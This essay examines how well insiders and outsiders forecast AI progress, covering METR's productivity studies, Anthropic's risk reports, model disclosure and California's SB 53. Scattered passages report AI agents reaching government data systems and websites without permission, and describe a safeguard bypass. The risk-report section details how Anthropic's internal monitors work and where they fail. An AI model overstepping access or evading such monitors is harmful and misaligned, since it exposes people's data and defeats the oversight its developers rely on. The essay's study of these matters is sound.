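People inside Anthropic describe the same limits. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Many of the extra ideas presumably fail. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code without accounting for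 quality.

Self-reports had been high all year, inside the company and elsewhere.

| When, in 2026 | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) |
| February to April | 349 technical workers, in METR's survey | Speed with AI tools | 3 times (median) |
| March | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times (median) |
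| October | Anthropic staff on Slack | Speed with the best internal model | About 12 times (average) |

The groups and questions differ, so the rise from 2 to 12 isn't a clean trend. Anthropic said the true figure in March was probably somewhat below 4.

METR (2026) also asked the 349 workers how much more *valuable* AI had made their work. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, compared with 3 times for speed. This is partly because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so the speed-up is large and real, but the project didn't have much need for a dashboard.

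Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to check the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about an experiment METR had run the year before.

### Developers who felt faster

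In that experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed it had saved them about 20 per cent of their time.

The trial is the best evidence that people misjudge their own speed-up, but it is poor evidence about current tools. A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial took part, and this time they were 18 per cent quicker with AI. The 47 new developers were 4 per cent quicker. Both results are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

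METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed tasks where AI helps most. Others left an AI agent running while they worked on something else, so it was unclear how many hours to count. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

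The sceptics who cited the 2025 trial were right that staff tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, but by 2026 anyone who took the trial to mean that AI gave no speed-up was wrong. Mowshowitz argues that insiders had been saying loudly for some time that progress was accelerating, and that people surprised by METR's November findings should have listened. The insiders do seem to have been right about the direction, but anyone who took 12 as the pace of the models would have been wrong by a factor of about six.

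### A survey that could err the other way

Staff don't always overstate what a model can do, and their answers depend heavily on the question, as an earlier Anthropic survey shows. In February 2026 the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Its usual tests had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

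METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the staff survey was weak evidence. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at an alarming 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. The survey began with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher level of danger, and the question appeared in a table of abilities that the company didn't expect to see within three months. Employees who were unsure could therefore tell which answer was convenient for the company.

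Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic asked those five, but not the other 11, what they had meant. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but pointed out that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

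METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from this model was very low, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the survey. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months, METR had tested it, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a field of research. If only Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model, METR would have had no evidence from public use.

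## How well the public, forecasters and officials have judged

If secrecy leaves outsiders badly informed, their predictions should be less accurate. Most outsiders have indeed underestimated AI over the past two years, though many of their mistakes were about things anyone could look up.

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly. Someone who expected a development in six to 18 months when these leaders said six would have had a good record.

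Other researchers have scored forecasts more formally. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people about the year ahead. Most had some experience in AI, and as a group they expected fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It describes its late 2025 round in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and its spring 2026 round in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table combines some of these results. Revenue is annualised, meaning a year's income at the current rate.

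| Who and when | Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | 2026 |
| 421 survey respondents, around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same respondents | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
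| Superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Score on a set of hard programming problems at the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| AI experts, April to May 2026 | Longest software task AI can do with 80% reliability at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

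The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The model solved five of them.

### Errors about public facts

The errors in forecasting FrontierMath scores are hard to blame on secrecy. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The survey respondents, who had no special access, had correctly predicted the 40 per cent months before Todd made his forecast. Some had probably seen OpenAI's public preview of o3.

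Todd attributes his errors to how he read public data. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. His forecasts improved once he corrected these mistakes.

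An older tournament had similar results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters gave AI's 2025 gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends and used no inside information, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

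Outsiders lacked one useful number when they predicted revenue for 2025. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40 per cent of the shortfall in the forecast. Respondents also underestimated growth during 2025, which employees couldn't have looked up in advance either.

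The respondents sometimes assumed too much secrecy. They expected AI to score 62 per cent on a set of professional hacking challenges, but it scored 82. Epoch AI says this was partly because many of them thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

Trusting a company's figures too much can also cause errors. In spring 2026 Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could do six-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. On 8 May, while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting forecasts, METR published its measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

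### How good the insiders' forecasts were

Todd's verdict on company leaders is imperfect evidence that inside knowledge helps. Leaders make vague public statements, often without probabilities, and whoever scores them has to decide which ones count. Leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and optimistic forecasts look good whenever progress is fast.

Some optimists expected progress sooner than it came. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and Claude helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

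The verdict on a revenue forecast can depend heavily on when it is scored. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a path to about $100 billion a year in AI revenue. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, using reports from spring 2026, judged the industry to be well behind that path. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $100 billion a year.

Current access to internal models doesn't seem to be essential for good forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI about a year before he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September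 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes people who work in the AI industry. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's account of its first three months of results, found no systematic difference between these panelists' forecasts and those of other experts. This is only mild evidence against insiders having a large advantage, because most people in the industry have never used a leading company's unreleased model.

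### The surprise at METR's findings

In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and many well-informed people were surprised. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Greenblatt knew that Anthropic's staff had estimated in March that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. According to Todd's spring article, he thought the true figure was about 1.6, which Todd reckoned would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Scepticism was reasonable, because METR's 2025 trial had shown that programmers can badly overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic itself thought that even a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress less than twice as fast.

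Todd wrote at the time that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, because Mythos Preview might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have used an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't repeat. Without inside information, he had no way to rule out the second possibility. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute, and Lorica reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration.

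Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people, and he thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot because of it must have been making a mistake beforehand. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The company had also released internal data in *When AI builds itself* and said publicly that AI was speeding up its work. Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

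He is right that the direction was public. The size was less clear, and Anthropic had withheld some of what outsiders needed to judge it. The public version of its August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Greenblatt's 1.2 was compatible with the public wording, but he would have learned from the private estimate that the company disagreed with him by a wide margin.

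Greenblatt also may not have been badly wrong. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the overall pace has doubled, AI would account for a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times, far above his range. But METR's estimate of the overall speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, and 80 per cent of that smaller acceleration would be a speed-up of about 1.3 times, the top of his range. This assumes that AI's share is the same in both cases, which nobody has shown.

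METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations, even with inside access, remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

### What governments knew in June 2026

Officials can do more than forecasters with what they learn, including more damage when they get it wrong. In two events in June 2026, governments acted, or failed to act, on very different amounts of information.

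That month an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took almost three months to report it, according to *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about it in the week of 21 September. OpenAI said there was no sign that the agent had seen patient records, but Australia's cyber agency was still investigating. The company then disclosed that its models had also reached US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 26 September Albanese was speaking of dozens of cases in which AI agents had obtained data they weren't allowed to see.

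Australian officials could not have learned about the intrusion into the portal from benchmarks or system cards. They could have looked for signs of it in the portal's records, but OpenAI was the obvious party to warn them. How to judge the company's delay depends on when its staff noticed. If they knew in June, they withheld information from a government about its own system for months. If they found out in September, the company hadn't known what its own agent had done, which is arguably worse. Environment minister Murray Watt called OpenAI's conduct completely unacceptable. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens senator who chairs an inquiry into AI, asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify.

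The US government acted within days, on information the public couldn't see. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a safer public version of Claude Mythos 5, which it gave only to a small group of organisations. On 12 June the White House sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees on work visas. Elizabeth Nolan Brown explains in the magazine Reason that the company had no immediate way to apply such a rule, so it shut off access for everyone.

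The letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Axios reported that the White House had acted after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, urgently warned that it had got around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said it understood that the government was concerned about a bypass of this kind. It said the examples it had seen were harmless or minor, involving simple flaws that other public models could also find. So Amazon and the White House may have known more about the attack than Anthropic did, even though Anthropic knew the model best.

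Accounts of the motive differ. A White House official told Axios that the administration had never wanted this to happen and that its "hands were tied". Brown thinks the order looks like retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two were already in litigation. Mike Masnick of Techdirt blames a more personal grudge. Anthropic had asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to review the bypass, and Axios reported that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired as head of cybersecurity in 2020, then praised her.

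Masnick's version doesn't fit the dates. Axios reported that Anthropic brought in Moussouris after publishing its reply to the Amazon report, and that reply came out the day the models went offline. The choice of reviewer may have prolonged the ban, but it can't have caused it. Axios also wrote that these events added "fuel to the fire", which implies that the dispute had already begun. Brown's explanation fits the dates better, though a long quarrel shows only that the administration had a motive.

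The administration could have tested part of its case with public information. Security specialists who protested the ban said the researchers whose work led to it had asked the model whether a given piece of code was insecure. They said GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also answer that question. If they were right, officials could have confirmed it by running a few comparisons on models anyone could use. If Amazon had found something worse, the officials who knew about it didn't disclose it, so no one else could judge whether the ban made sense.

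### How to separate the explanations

Withheld facts clearly explain the Medicare case and part of the surprise at METR's findings. They explain little of the FrontierMath error, because public trends were enough to make a good forecast. Even Anthropic didn't know whether its own speed-up was more than twofold, and its longer-range forecasts may prove too bold. It has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance at about 6 per cent, using his own more precise definition. That dispute should soon be settled, although a single outcome can't show which side generally forecasts better.

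A better test would put the same questions to employees and outsiders on the same day, seal the answers and score them later. Some questions should be about the employees' own company and others about its rivals. If private information helps, employees should have a clear advantage on their own company's models and a much smaller one on other companies' models. The test could also check Buck Shlegeris's estimate that inside information is worth 2.5 months. If the estimate is right, outsiders who answer again 2.5 months later should do about as well as employees did the first time.

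Employees may have been more optimistic about AI before they joined, though, and would then look well informed whenever progress was fast. To avoid this problem, the organisers could randomly divide outsiders into three groups. The first would forecast unaided, the second would study a good summary of the public evidence before forecasting, and the third would get that summary plus the company's private data. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would show how much outsiders lose by overlooking public facts. Any further improvement in the third group would show how much accuracy they lose because of secrecy, and that group's remaining error would be roughly the same as insiders'.

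METR's team had an experience similar to the last treatment. Its researchers expected little acceleration, but after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data they concluded that the pace had about doubled. There were no other groups for comparison, so nobody can tell how much their view would have changed after 11 weeks with the public evidence alone.

Parts of this test already exist. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collected predictions about benchmarks, revenue and how much AI speeds up work, and most should be ready to score within weeks. Comparing employees with outsiders would require knowing where the respondents worked. The revenue question would be awkward because Anthropic is now a listed company, and an employee's honest forecast could reveal something shareholders don't know. Sealing the answers until the company published its results would avoid most of this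 problem.

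## What model cards and risk reports reveal

Much of what outsiders know about Claude Mythos Preview and Model 2 comes from documents that Anthropic wrote. These documents grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. At the time, companies were releasing machine-learning models with little explanation of what they were for or when they failed. Mitchell and her colleagues suggested a one- to two-page record with nine parts: basic details of the model, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance, measures of success, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

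"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommended that companies break down results by group, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a program that analyses faces is right 99 per cent of the time for most people but only 60 per cent for a group that makes up a tenth of the test. Its overall score would still be about 95 per cent.

This format suited a small program with one job. A chatbot has thousands of uses, so companies began to write longer system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model and the harmful things testers got it to do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long, and the card for Mythos Preview, three years later, has 244 pages. But OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, its training data or how much computing power it had used, citing competition and safety. Companies now publish far more about dangers than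 Mitchell and colleagues asked for, but often much less about how they made the model.

### Models that never get a card

Mitchell and colleagues were writing about released models, and companies still normally publish a card on the day of release. The public therefore got GPT-4's card about seven months after OpenAI finished pretraining, and a model that stays inside the company usually gets no card at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a company might use a new product's card to explain how internal models helped build it, but the card has no natural place for everything else those models do, such as running experiments for a later model.

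Mythos Preview was an exception, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April, when the general public couldn't use it. Anthropic also published a separate assessment of the danger from misalignment, which it rated "very low, but higher than for previous models". But staff had already been using the model for six weeks, and Anthropic had a reason to publish because it was announcing the model and giving it to partners.

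Model 2 had no such launch, and the public learned about it from a risk report, which Anthropic publishes on a schedule whether or not it has a product to release. The first came out in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. The schedule limits how long the public has to wait, but the information still goes out of date. The August report covers models up to 15 July, so its information was already a month old when it was published. If the next report comes six months later with the same delay, readers will be relying on seven-month-old information just before it appears. At the recent pace of 2.4 points a month on Anthropic's capability index, its models could gain about 17 points in those seven months, compared with about 10 if reports were quarterly.

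### What the audits measure

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its 100 yes-or-no questions cover how a company built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports. It fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

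The fall doesn't prove that every company became more secretive, because the researchers had added new questions, including some on usage and monitoring, and were scoring several companies, including xAI, for the first time. But scores were low even so, and companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and what happens once people are using the model. The largest American developers mostly scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little benefit in a high one.

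Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers that last stage, after release. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 documents to assess how well 13 organisations report their models' effects. It judged that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing how people use AI, and moderate progress in reporting incidents, sharing user feedback and supporting research on social effects. The others had made only limited progress on incidents, and the summary contains conflicting ratings of their progress on usage, "limited" and "moderate". The public now has more information than ever about what people use AI for, but still can't tell how common serious harms are. Partnership on AI also warns that companies and lawmakers increasingly favour private disclosure.

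Both audits mainly cover products people can already use, so a company could do well in either and still have a much stronger model that it has never mentioned.

### What outsiders learned from the August risk report

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and much of it was new even to people who follow the company closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports. He found several embarrassing facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

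Some disclosures describe how Anthropic monitors its own models at work, which benchmark scores could not reveal. An older Claude model reads the output of most internal users. Another reads about a quarter of the exchanges in which a model using one of the common coding tools might take consequential actions. Further filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, and researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week. In two cases, the filters also removed most of the true alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what goes unmonitored, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off.

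The report also corrected an earlier risk rating, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blogger Mowshowitz. Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and retroactively raised its February rating for one category of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". The February rating was presumably sincere, since Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap. But a company can only report what it has noticed, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic notices enough. He points to an evaluation in which its models got unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to check its old records.

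The ratings are hard to interpret. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz was inclined to say "medium". As far as he can tell, nobody has strictly defined these words, so it's hard to see what evidence could show either rating to be wrong.

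Readers also disagreed about why Anthropic wasn't releasing Model 2. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains with no intention of releasing. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the decision to fears about misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thought Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Only Anthropic has direct knowledge of the reason, but its explanation is also the least alarming. The database entry shows how easily readers could mistake a guess about an unreleased model for an official finding.

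METR reviewed parts of the report, which gave outsiders some help in judging it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light and was based only on the company's internal version of the report.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports drew on information that the public didn't have. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it received a version with five passages that the public never saw. In its review of the February risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim. METR's agreement relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

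### What companies could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that a company should answer about the models it uses for sensitive internal work, such as research, writing training data or maintaining its systems. They include models that are also sold to customers, because a model that rewrites a company's training code needs supervision whether or not customers can use it. The table summarises their four categories.

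| Category | What to disclose | What outsiders would gain | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public benchmarks; where internal models are well ahead of public ones; the share of computing power they get | An early sign of dangerous abilities and of faster progress | Rivals learn the company's strategy or feel pressed to speed up | Publish rounded figures, or publish after a delay |
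| Usage | The tasks; how long models work without human steering; how much of their work an expert reviews | An idea of how much damage an internal accident could do | Rivals learn how the company works; the press or regulators object | Describe the work in general terms and give the specifics to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitors | Some assurance, and a chance for experts to find weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to avoid detection | Send the sensitive details through the secure channels that auditors use |
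| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems; what happens after an alarm | A way to tell who is accountable and how few people are in control | The company avoids looking for problems that it would have to reveal | Let outsiders review the sensitive parts in confidence |

The benchmark scores may be the least useful item under capabilities. The paper suggests two tests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledges that the best models may soon be too good for them. The choice of test also greatly affects how large an improvement appears. Model 2 barely beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, but Mowshowitz reports that it solved 62.8 per cent of the problems on CoBench, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

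If a company reported moving half its chips from serving customers to running internal models, outsiders could infer that it found those models very useful. Competitors could infer the same thing and hurry to copy the company. If publishing the share of computing power used internally might make the race worse, Charnock and colleagues would therefore send it only to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

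One proposed measure of usage is the proportion of changes to the code that trains new models that a human expert reviews. This seems an unusually good measure to ask for. A company can report it as one number, a rival would learn little from it, and a fall would be a warning that people were losing track of what their models were building. Companies already publish vaguer statements about usage. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to debug the training of later versions of Codex. The proposal acknowledges that reporting privately doesn't solve everything. If a company lets its models work for days without supervision, a regulator who reads that in a private report may still object, and arguably should.

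They distinguish between safety measures that train a model to behave well and those that catch it when it doesn't. A company can usually explain the training without helping anyone get around it, but an attacker can use an exact description of a monitor to learn what to avoid. Secrecy can also keep a company from learning about its own weaknesses. David Rein, a METR researcher, found several new ones in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring after the company let him attack it for three weeks. But since models are trained on public text, a future Claude may well learn about the weaknesses that Anthropic described in August.

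If the governance category requires a company to publish whatever its internal reviews find, its managers may prefer less thorough reviews. Confidential reviews would help, although the public would then have to trust the reviewer. A company might also read its rivals' disclosures, find a rival with weaker rules, and conclude that its own are good enough.

Reporting everything on the full list would take a lot of work, so Charnock and colleagues pick four questions to start with. Where are the internal models well ahead of the public ones? What safety measures apply to them? Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds them? How much of the training code do human experts review? They want companies to answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. California and New York already require confidential quarterly summaries about internal use,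 so companies would be writing much of this anyway.

They admit that outsiders would find the answers hard to verify, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use a published statement against them. That is a fair argument about false statements, but it's less reassuring about true ones that leave out something important, as one sentence in the August report did.

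### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary of the July version of the policy, a model crosses this threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

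Anthropic described this threshold as a potential early warning of the danger. In the most acute case it describes, AI improves AI in a feedback loop that produces an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. The policy lists work the company plans to finish by the time it reaches the threshold, including ambitious new security research and complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to finishing all of this work, which would put the company behind its own plan if it had already crossed the threshold.

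METR read a private version of the same report. Brinsa reports that in this version the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's own calculation from one indicator was 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. If the best guess were 1.9, with a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 37 per cent. Anthropic presumably thought the chance was lower, because it suspected the estimate was too high, but it still called a figure above 2 plausible. A reader of the public version could easily have thought that Anthropic had ruled this out.

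News reports repeated the sentence accurately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors on the day of publication that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Mowshowitz, who read the whole report, did only a little better. He wrote that Anthropic thought there was an acceleration, "just not quite 2x yet". This happened to be close to the private estimate, and he found the company's graph of modest progress hard to square with what he was seeing. But he could not have known that Anthropic itself thought it might already have passed 2x.

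Later publications didn't correct the impression. Mowshowitz cites estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7 from Anthropic's next system cards. These numbers may measure something slightly different from the August estimate. But someone who followed them in order would have thought the company's estimate was rising towards two in the autumn, when its private estimate had been just under two in the summer.

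The correction came on 5 November, 83 days after the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold at the time. Anthropic had written something close to this in private, so the two barely disagreed, but the public had received a firmer statement than either would have made to the other.

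The August wording looks worse because the policy includes the words "or expect". A company that thinks it is at 1.9 and still accelerating might well expect to pass two soon, and that expectation would be enough to cross the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, had already reached the same conclusion from the public documents.

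Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It published the report, with a discussion of the threshold, and gave METR the private version that made the comparison possible. It also warned readers in August that it was less confident than before, and its central estimate was below two. Sam McCandlish, the cofounder responsible for the policy, has since said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much. Brinsa quotes him in an account of METR's separate assessment of that speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from that assessment. White (2026) defends those cuts on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December to a British parliamentary committee. White says the details could help other developers go faster, but accepts that leaving them out makes METR's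 work hard to verify.

That defence is much stronger for a training method or a table of internal measurements than for the missing half of the August sentence. "Probably a little under two, possibly over" doesn't explain how to achieve the speed-up. Publishing it might have encouraged rivals to hurry, which is a real concern, but they had already read that the speed-up was significant. Anthropic could have published the range and kept the evidence behind it private.

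## What companies must tell governments and what staff may disclose

In August 2026, California law required Anthropic to send state officials a confidential summary of any catastrophic dangers it had assessed in the models its staff were using, but it did not require the company to tell the public about Model 2. Most law on unreleased models works roughly this way. The public can read a company's general safety plan, while a government office receives some information about the models themselves.

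### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or by escaping human control.

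Each large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the company protects the files of unreleased models, manages the risk that an internal model gets around oversight, and reviews a model's dangers before releasing it or deciding to "use it extensively internally". Mythos Preview was the first model whose alignment Anthropic reviewed before internal use, and the review came less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The law may have encouraged this, or the timing may be a coincidence.

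A developer must publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or testing. A model that only employees use needs no public report. Giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations for defensive work probably counted as deployment, so the law probably required the developer to publish a small part of what is in that model's 244-page system card.

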